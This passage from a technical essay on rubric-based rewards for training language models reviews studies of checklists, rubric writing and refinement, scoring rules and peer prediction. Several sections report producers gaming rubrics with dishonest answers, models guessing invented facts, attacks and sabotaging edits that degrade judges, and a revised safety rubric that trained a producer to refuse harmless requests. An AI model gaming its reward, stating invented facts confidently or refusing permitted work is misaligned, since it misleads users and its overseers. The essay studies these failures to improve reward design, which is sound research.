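| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The judge read the reference answer when there was no rubric, and the rubric writer read it when there was one. A rubric alone added 8.1 points, and a reference answer alone added 7.8. A rubric still added 4.2 points when a reference answer was available, so both are worth having.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, argue that a judge without a checklist has to decide for itself what matters. When they had such a judge score translations of "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. A judge with a checklist, which asked among other things whether the translation was accurate and complete, gave the correct translation 95.2 and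 the fragments 0.

The researchers wrote checklists for 130,000 prompts from real conversations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored answers on each item from 0 to 100, with small programs helping on tasks that language models do badly, such as counting letters. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They repeated the training with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, picking the better answers instead.

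| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt followed (strict) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| FollowBench, all constraints satisfied | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted win rate | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

Checklists were the only scorer that never made the model worse. They did best on the first three tests, where prompts contain explicit requirements, but the reward model did as well or better on the two tests of general conversation. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The reward model was also much better at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones on RewardBench (93.0 per cent against 71.4), and Viswanathan and colleagues say that their checklists don't replace safety training. Marking was also slow,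 taking about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, because the judge marked every item 25 times. Five marks per item took 55 per cent less time and kept much of the benefit.

The results in a newer paper, *OpenRubrics* by Liu, Xu and colleagues, are harder to interpret. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and another to judge by them. Together the models averaged 70.1 per cent across a range of preference tests, compared with 61.7 for RM-R1, the best rival of similar size. But RM-R1 also drafts criteria before it judges, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 57.7 when it used rubrics without the extra training. The result is therefore stronger evidence for training a model to use rubrics well than for rubrics themselves. In the paper's more direct test of rubrics, a commercial judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, averaged 64.9 per cent without them and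 71.3 with rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini. Some of that gain may come from adding a second model, and on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 79.6 per cent.

### Expert and machine authors

Experts are expensive, so most training rubrics come from language models. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, training on physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8 per cent. Training on rubrics written by a language model gave 35.9 per cent when the model had a reference answer and 32.0 per cent when it didn't.

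Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger difference. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many pairs the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58 per cent of the time. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points, and having the models generate more rubric material did little to close the gap. The models were good at listing explicit instructions but missed requirements that a person would infer. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt mentions neither.

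The two findings are compatible, because the models that wrote criteria in *RubricBench* saw only the prompt and had no reference answer, which would have supplied much of what an expert knows. The tests also differed. *RubricBench* selected pairs that would mislead a careless judge, while Gunjal and colleagues measured average performance after training.

Machine-written rubrics often leave out the specific values and details that experts include. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared machine-written rubrics with experts' rubrics on three finance benchmarks, counting a match only when the machine's criterion included the right value, such as a figure. Directly generated rubrics matched 32.5 to 46.4 per cent of the experts' criteria, and rubrics generated with expert guidance matched 40.7 to 80.8 per cent. When the count ignored values, another method, Qworld, covered more of the experts' criteria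 than the guided method did, yet its scores agreed least with the experts' scores on all three benchmarks. A rubric can therefore cover all the right topics and still be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics missed the detailed clinical criteria in physicians' rubrics, and that the model wrote better rubrics when it was shown examples for similar questions.

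Language models also write better criteria when they can see some answers. Viswanathan and colleagues had four small models answer each prompt, then asked a larger one to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. In a manual check of 50 prompts, 90 per cent of the checklist items tested a single thing, compared with 68 per cent when the larger model saw only the prompt. A model trained with these checklists satisfied every constraint in 75.3 per cent of FollowBench prompts, compared with 72.8 per cent for one trained with the prompt-only checklists.

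*OpenRubrics* gives the rubric writer a preferred answer and a rejected one. For example, one prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The writer gets a hard rule from the prompt, that the sentence must be negative. Comparing the answers helps it find less obvious principles, such as keeping the sentence's structure. The method then discards any rubric that doesn't lead a judge to choose the answer people preferred. But a criterion can still pass this filter if it favors the right answer for the wrong reason. If people preferred the longer answer for its content, a criterion that rewards length would pass.

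### What makes a criterion usable

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their rubric writer rules that would suit a human author equally well. Each criterion should test one thing. A criterion that asks for both the name of the first American president and his number of terms should be split in two, because a judge can't correctly mark an answer that gets only one right. A criterion should also contain the facts needed to apply it. A judge could wrongly accept Toronto under "mentions the capital city of Canada", whereas "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" gives the judge the correct answer.

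Criteria can be split too far. Some pieces of advice are useful only together, such as a drug's dose and the condition that makes that dose dangerous. If each earns points separately, an answer that gives the dose but omits the condition can get half the credit, even though it could hurt someone. In such cases, a compound criterion that requires both is better.

Another of these rules is that a model should fail about half the criteria, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. If every answer in a group meets a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and to the mean, so it cancels out. A yes-or-no criterion that a share *p* of the answers meet has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it, 0.09 when nine in ten do, and 0 when all do. A criterion can therefore be vital to the reader and have no effect on training, so its weight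 is a poor guide to that effect.

This may be one reason careful weighting helped so little in practice. Gunjal and colleagues labelled criteria as Essential (worth 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9). Their model scored 37.2 per cent on a HealthBench subset with all the criteria and labels, 38.8 without the labels, the same 37.2 without the pitfalls, and 34.9 with only the essential criteria. They suspect the machine-written pitfalls were weak, since writing a good one means predicting how a model will go wrong. A lack of good absence criteria also affects what a producer learns to put into its answers.

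Weights don't prevent minor virtues from outweighing a major failure. With the values above, a rubric with one essential criterion and five optional ones gives 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, to an answer that meets all the optional criteria but misses the essential one. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.4. If no answer can be good without meeting the essential criterion, the developer should give zero to any answer that misses it.

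Marks can also take several forms. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no marks are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques contain more information but are hard to turn into a number. A scale with a description for each level falls between the two.

Criteria written for each prompt usually work better than a fixed list. When Gunjal and colleagues applied the same generic criteria to every prompt, such as "response is concise", the trained model did worse because the list missed what each question needed. But in Viswanathan and colleagues' first experiments, which used only prompt-specific criteria, the models being trained sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, much like the vague texts that reward models overrated. The researchers therefore gave every checklist an additional criterion, with the maximum weight, that required the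 answer to address the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

### Refining a rubric on the best answers

A rubric written from the prompt alone often gives several good answers the same score. *Chasing the Tail* explains why this matters more than errors among poor answers. If training maximises the score minus a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained producer π is related to the starting producer π<sub>0</sub> by

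$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting producer's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63 per cent of its answers score above 0.9. If the scorer ranks every answer correctly, average true quality, on the same scale, rises from 0.50 to 0.90. It still rises to 0.90 if the scorer reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, but only to 0.60 if it reverses the order of the better half.

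*Chasing the Tail* therefore concentrates on the best answers available. It collects 16 answers to a prompt from several strong models and scores them with the current rubric. A language model then compares the top two and adds a criterion to the rubric based on how they differ. The process then repeats. In one medical case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The model added a criterion requiring the answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

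The researchers tested the rubrics by measuring how often they ranked two good answers in the same order as GPT-4.1 did. Agreement was 40.3 per cent for the initial rubrics, 42.2 after a single comparison between two weaker answers, 47.9 after four rounds of comparison between diverse strong answers, and 49.2 after four rounds on a less varied set. All of these figures are below 50 per cent because ties counted as errors. After training on the medical prompts, the producer's win rate against a stronger model was 34.4 per cent with the rubrics refined on diverse answers and 21.7 per cent with the initial ones. The producer's quality also held up for longer with the refined rubrics when training continued.

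GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the improvement may reflect its own biases. The researchers used the same model for both to keep disagreement between judges out of the comparison. The improvement was smaller on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, where the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The method itself also carries a risk, because a difference between two excellent answers doesn't always make one of them better.

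### Attacking a rubric before training

Testing a rubric on good answers can't reveal every weakness, because a producer in training will also try bad ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bad answers could beat rubrics written by eleven recent language models, using 150 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying documents. One question asked for a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection, but a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. An attacking model gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why the documents didn't support any figure scored 36.

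Qin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. Attacks succeeded on 8 per cent of questions against rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and on 26 per cent against rubrics written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 of the hardest questions, no attack succeeded against rubrics based on a careful list of what the evidence allowed, so safe rubrics were possible for these questions. The exact rates are uncertain because changing only the set-up of the model that checked for dishonesty raised the success rate against one set of rubrics from 33.3 per cent to 75.6 per cent in one case and 66.7 per cent in another.

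Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks to improve the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, works as follows:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacker reads the rubric, writes a complete but bad answer, and describes what is wrong with it.
3. The training judge marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer meets every criterion.
4. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the marks, checks that the defect is real and serious.
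5. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect, using a record of past attacks to preserve earlier repairs.
6. The training judge marks the bad answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria have survived.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. In one example, the bad answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric gives this answer full marks because it checks only the capital's name. The repaired rubric adds the missing factual check. An answer could still invent a false population for Paris, so the repaired rubric protects only against the kinds of error the attacker thought of.

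Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known winners. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the winner 77.09 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.11 for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 73.97 for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. It was important that the attacker wrote out deliberately bad answers. Accuracy was 71.69 per cent when it only described possible defects and 72.80 when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad.

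They then trained three small producers on 2,000 prompts and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 settings, though some margins were narrow. For example, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.43 per cent with RubricArmor and 42.15 per cent with a simple checklist method. The trained producers also had the highest average scores on a hard subset of HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in writing the rubrics or in training.

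None of this measures gaming directly, and Yang and colleagues call their evidence on it indirect. Nobody wrote the answer pairs to exploit a rubric, and language models judged the trained producers. The attacker, quality judge and repair model all use the same underlying model, so an error it can't recognise will get past all of them. The rule that an attack must earn full marks also misses bad answers that earn only partial marks. In GRPO, a bad answer that meets four out of five criteria still gains probability if the rest of its group meet three.

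### Edits that pass the benchmark

Developers keep revising rubrics after testing them, and usually check each revision against a benchmark. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026; a version at ICLR 2026 is titled *When Rubrics Backfire*) shows that a revision can pass this check and still make the judge much worse outside the benchmark. The rubrics it studies are general instructions for comparing two answers, such as how to decide which is less harmful.

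The researchers used one dataset as the benchmark and another, representing the kind of material the judge would later work on, as the target. A language model proposed revisions to the rubric. From those that preserved the judge's accuracy on the benchmark, a search chose the one that most reduced its accuracy on the target. In the worst case, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6 to 70.6 per cent, while accuracy on the target fell 27.9 points, from 82.6 to 54.7 per cent. The largest loss on tests of helpfulness was 9.5 points. The revised rubrics looked harmless, and people who compared them with the originals without knowing which was which tended to prefer the revised ones.

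A determined saboteur, or an automatic optimiser with a bad objective, could cause the 27.9-point loss. Ordinary revision did less damage. When the language model tried only to improve benchmark results, the same judge's accuracy on the target changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points across four pairs of datasets. A loss of 4.7 points is still serious for a change that appeared to be an improvement.

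The damage carried over to producers. In one example, a revised safety rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest choice, and a producer trained on the judge's decisions began to refuse harmless requests. On target material, an independent judge preferred producers trained with the revised rubrics to those trained with the originals only about 40 per cent of the time.

Common precautions gave limited protection. In the worst case, a majority vote among three judges reduced the loss only from 27.9 to 25.7 points. Requiring the revised rubric to also pass a second benchmark did not reduce the loss at all, because neither benchmark was similar enough to the target. After each revision, developers should therefore test the judge on human-labelled examples of the prompts it will mark, and keep those examples away from any person or system that edits the rubric.

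## Rewarding detail without rewarding guesses

A rubric criterion that specifies the exact value required helps the judge, but it encourages guessing when the producer has no reliable value to give. The right value earns the points, while a wrong value and an honest "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

### Why guessing is the best policy

Let *p* be the chance that the producer's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the expected score for answering is

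$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

and the expected score for abstaining is 0. Answering wins whenever *p* is above zero. A birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and even that beats admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the general version: whatever a test-taker believes about which answer is correct, abstaining is never the best response to a right-or-wrong grader. They also asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

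The same scoring favours false precision. If only a specific date gets credit, "sometime in autumn" scores zero even when it is true, so a guess like "September 30" has a higher expected score.

GRPO trains the producer to act on this incentive. Suppose the producer writes four answers to a question far beyond its knowledge, and three abstain while one guesses. If the guess is wrong, all four score 0, so every advantage is 0 and guessing doesn't become less likely. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each abstention gets −0.58, which makes guessing more likely.

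Kalai and colleagues use this argument to explain why language models still make false statements despite so much effort to prevent them. When a model first learns to imitate text, some errors are unavoidable because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those, but developers compete on benchmarks that discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10 with a rubric, but an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer containing an invented fact.

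Learned scorers can have the same fault without any explicit rule. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

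$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the producer should abstain. With an 80 per cent chance it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

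Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold, *t*. The best policy at every threshold is then to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A tester can check whether a model follows this policy by varying *t* and seeing whether its answers change accordingly. If the threshold is hidden, models can't adapt to it, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty.

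A developer who trains with GRPO should also check that the algorithm preserves the penalty. In the earlier group of one guess and three abstentions, now with a penalty of 3, a right guess gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the guess has an advantage of 1.73. A wrong guess gives −3, 0, 0 and 0, and an advantage of −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so in such groups training rewards guesses with more than a 50 per cent chance of being right, whatever *t* the developer chose. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the advantage is 0.75 for a right guess and −2.25 for a wrong one, and the threshold returns to 75 per cent.

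There are reasonable objections to the scheme. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the question and the user, and Kalai and colleagues concede that nobody can set the penalty case by case. Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also treats a slightly wrong date like a dangerous dose, and leaves out other honest responses such as asking what the question means. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails. A harder objection to answer is that the benchmarks may not be what keeps models guessing, since the proof shows which policy scores best but not how far developers have followed it.

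### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a language model marks each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm's "hallucination rate" estimates how often the tested model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the tested model didn't answer correctly.

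The firm put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model with a rate of 50 per cent can be wrong in far fewer than half of the answers it gives. Claude Opus 5.5 had that rate and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 48. Together, the two figures imply that out of 100 questions it got about 65 right and 17 wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 17 or so. Roughly one in five of its answers was therefore wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had a very low rate but gave much less information. It got 48 right and about 2 wrong, and gave no full answer to half of the questions.

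Which model did better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported results on an older set of questions, where Argon had 50 per cent accuracy and a 15 per cent hallucination rate, and GPT-6 Astra had 63 per cent accuracy and a 51 per cent hallucination rate. Argon was therefore wrong on about 7.5 per cent of all questions and Astra on about 18.9 per cent. The table applies three penalties to those results.

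| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold *t* | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 27.5 | 6.4 |

The middle row is the firm's own net score, which it published as 42 and 43. Astra wins clearly when errors carry no penalty, the two nearly tie at a penalty of 1, and Argon wins clearly at 3. The reason for stating the penalty in the prompt is that both models might have answered differently if it had been there.

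Results over the past year give mixed support to Kalai and colleagues. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. So a developer can greatly reduce guessing while most benchmarks still reward it. But on the newer questions, the rate then rose from 50 per cent in GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent in GPT-6.2 Astra, while the model gained 5 points on the firm's overall index. That index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent. This looks like a case of what Kalai and colleagues had warned about, that gains elsewhere would outweigh a separate measure of guessing.

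### Scoring a stated probability

A threshold gives the producer only two options, answering or abstaining. A scorer can ask for more by having the producer state a probability *q* that its answer is right. It then needs a rule that rewards honest probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the true chance *p*, the expected score is best when *q* = *p*. Write *a* = 1 if the answer turns out right and *a* = 0 if it turns out wrong. Two standard proper rules, written as penalties, are

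$$\text{Brier: } (q-a)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic: } -a\log q-(1-a)\log(1-q)$$

Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Under the Brier rule, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while an exaggerated report of 0.9 has one of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The exaggerated report does better when the answer is right, but its larger penalty when the answer is wrong outweighs this. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the reported one is *q*, the expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so any departure from *p*, up or down, adds to it. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalties are 0.61 for the honest report and 0.76 for the exaggerated one.

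Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the distance between *q* and *a*, an honest 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a claim of certainty receives only 0.30. A producer trained on that rule would learn to sound certain about anything more likely true than false.

The logarithmic rule is much harsher on confident errors, since its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. It can also score how well one model predicts another's answer.

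Properness guarantees only that reporting an honest probability gives the best expected score once someone has chosen the claim and can check it. "Paris is in France", stated with full confidence, gets a perfect score but may be of no use to the person who asked. The score also depends on the value of *a* that the marker assigns. If a language model marks the answers and tends to accept a certain kind of error, the best *q* is the probability that the model will approve the claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

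### Training with a calibration reward

A producer that chooses its own answers can exploit a proper rule used alone. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of zero, and incur no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding the Brier rule to an ordinary reward for being right:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

When the producer reports *q* honestly, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the producer does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Using the logarithmic rule instead doesn't work, because an answer with a 50 per cent chance would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 available for a deliberate error at zero confidence. The producer would do better to give a deliberate error whenever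 its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Multiplying the threshold scheme's points by 1 − *t* means that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. If a producer faces every threshold from 0 to 1 and answers whenever *t* is below *q*, a right answer earns *q* − *q*²/2 on average over all the thresholds, and a wrong one loses *q*²/2. Doubling both amounts gives *R*. Stating a probability of *q* is therefore equivalent to saying that one would answer at every threshold below *q*.

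One practical difference is that this reward still favours giving a best guess with a low probability attached, because *p*² is never negative. Such a guess helps only if the reader sees the probability.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B with only the right-or-wrong reward. They also trained a separate model to predict when that copy was right.

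Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by stated confidence. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
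| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while the calibration reward halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also note that the model could give high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but accuracy on unrelated datasets was 50.9 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent after ordinary training.

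The model trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibrated model's error was 0.09 without the analysis. Omitting it also cut the calibrated model's average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the ordinary model's 92.

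These experiments used short answers that a program could compare with a known solution. Most questions that need a rubric have long answers with many claims, and no single probability describes such an answer well.

### Long answers contain many small guesses

In a long answer, each detail that nobody checks is a chance to guess without penalty. Suppose a criterion gives 3 points for the year a company was founded, and the producer has a 20 per cent chance of getting it right. Adding a year raises the expected score by 0.6 points. If no absence criterion covers invented dates, a wrong year loses no points, which is one reason false claims can multiply under rubric training.

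Some graders reward the appearance of detail on purpose. In one of Artificial Analysis' workplace tests, the judge sees the submitted report but not the files it cites, so the firm tells the judge to check whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", not whether the sources support them. This keeps the judge from failing good reports for citations it can't open, but a precise invented citation would also pass.

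Checking every claim changes the calculation. In an invented example, a producer could include ten details, five with a 95 per cent chance of being true and five with a 60 per cent chance. The table shows the expected score for two possible answers, assuming that errors are independent.

| Scoring | Five safer details only | All ten details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per true detail, nothing for a false one | 4.75 | 7.75 |
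| 1 per true detail, −3 per false one | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 per detail, but 0 for the whole answer if any is false | 3.87 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, the longer answer scores much higher than the shorter one, even though it contains more than two false details on average. With a penalty of 3 per false detail, the shorter answer scores higher, because each doubtful detail has an expected score of −0.6, as in the single-question case.

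The all-or-nothing rule in the last row also favours the shorter answer. Artificial Analysis uses a version of it for legal work, where any material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. But the threshold for each new detail rises as the answer gets longer. Adding a detail to an answer that already has *k* raises the expected score only if the new detail's chance of being true exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 50 per cent for the second detail and 90 per cent for the tenth. The rule also gives zero to both an answer with one error and one with six, so a model trained with GRPO can't learn from the score which is better. Kalai and colleagues likewise suggest counting degrees of error in open-ended answers.

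If claim-by-claim scoring awards a point for every true claim, the producer can collect points by stating obvious facts. A safer design gives credit only for claims that meet a criterion in the rubric and deducts points for false claims wherever they occur.

The checker's mistakes also weaken the penalty for guessing. If it accepts half of all false claims and gives them the full point, a false claim loses 1 point on average instead of 3, and the threshold for including a detail falls from 75 to 50 per cent. If it accepts three in four, guessing again carries no average penalty. A checker is likely to miss more errors about obscure matters than about familiar ones, so training could shift the producer's guesses toward details that are hard to look up.

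The main drawback is the number of judgements required. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, Artificial Analysis has a language model judge each of 1,275 criteria separately and gives every model five attempts at each task, which takes 6,375 judge calls per model tested. The judge doesn't see the source documents, so it can't catch a false claim that falls outside the criteria. Training requires many more judgements. With 2,000 prompts, eight answers to each and 20 claims per answer, one pass takes 320,000 checks, compared with 16,000 if the judge marks each answer once. Many of those checks would also need a search or a reference document.

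A developer can check a random fifth of the claims in each finished answer and multiply their marks by five, which reduces the pass to 64,000 checks. Each detail keeps the same expected score, so the threshold doesn't change. Individual scores become noisier, and training may need more answers to average out the noise.

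## Scoring an answer by what it tells about other answers

A penalty for wrong details works only if a checker can recognise them, and for a hard question there may be no such checker. Peer prediction instead scores an answer by how well it helps predict what someone else wrote about the same question. It aims to give honest, informative answers the highest scores even when nobody knows the truth.

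Write *A* for the answer to be scored and *B* for another answer to the same question, written independently. A language model, here called the predictor, estimates the probability of *B* twice, once after reading *A* and once without it. The score is the difference between the logarithms:

$$\text{score}(A) = \log P(B \mid A) - \log P(B)$$

This is the 2015 chatbot formula at λ = 1, with another answer in place of the message.

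Suppose a home baker posts a recipe and asks why the loaf didn't rise. Answer *B* says the hot water killed the yeast. Without reading any other answer, the predictor gives *B* a probability of 0.2.

| Answer to be scored | Probability of *B* after reading it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Your water was at 70°C, which kills yeast. | 0.6 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Many things can affect how bread rises. | 0.22 | ln 1.1 = 0.10 |
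| You used too much salt. | 0.1 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

The vague answer earns almost no points. The wrong answer loses points without anyone checking it, but only because *B* was right. If *B* had also blamed the salt, the wrong answer would probably have scored best.

### Why honesty can pay without an answer key

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 for simple ratings such as "good" and "bad". *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the mechanism uses one reviewer's rating to predict a second reviewer's, then pays the first reviewer for the prediction's accuracy under the logarithmic scoring rule. Because that rule is proper, a reviewer expects the highest payment when the prediction matches what she believes the second rating will be, and an honest rating produces that prediction.

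Peer prediction differs from paying people to agree. Suppose six in seven diners like a restaurant. If one diner liked it, the chance that the next one also did is 90 per cent, and if she had a bad meal, it is 60 per cent. If the restaurant paid for agreement, the unhappy diner should say "good", because that would match the next rating 60 per cent of the time. Under peer prediction, a rating of "bad" lowers the predicted chance that the next diner liked the meal from 86 to 60 per cent, which matches her own belief. On average, she earns 0.20 by saying "bad" and loses 0.11 by falsely saying "good".

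The method works only if one person's experience is related to another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed because its scoring statistic was independent of what the grader had observed. In that situation, always giving the same grade is rewarded at least as well as grading honestly.

Whoever runs the 2005 mechanism also has to know the probabilities in advance, such as the 90 and 60 per cent here. Later designs estimated them from many similar tasks, or had participants predict one another's answers. Both approaches work best when the possible answers can be listed, as with ratings and multiple-choice questions but not paragraphs of text.

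### From ratings to free text

Lu and colleagues noticed that a language model estimates how probable one text is given another, so it can supply the missing probabilities. They designed their method for human reviewers of papers and restaurants. In the main version, a language model first rewrites each review as a list of judgements in a standard style, so that reviewers gain little from writing in similar styles. A second model scores the first review by the log-probability of the second review given the first. The score leaves out log *P*(*B*), which the first reviewer can't influence. Assuming that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, they prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a reviewer can gain very little by changing strategy if the others don't change theirs.

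A review can also earn points for easy remarks. Stating what the paper is about, for example, makes the second review more predictable by narrowing down the subject. Lu and colleagues remove this credit by showing the predictor a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, before either review. The invented figures below show the effect for one judgement in a second review, that the experiments were too small. Each score subtracts the log-probability of that judgement with no first review, so that the columns are comparable.

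| First review | Probability without abstract | Score | Probability with abstract | Score |
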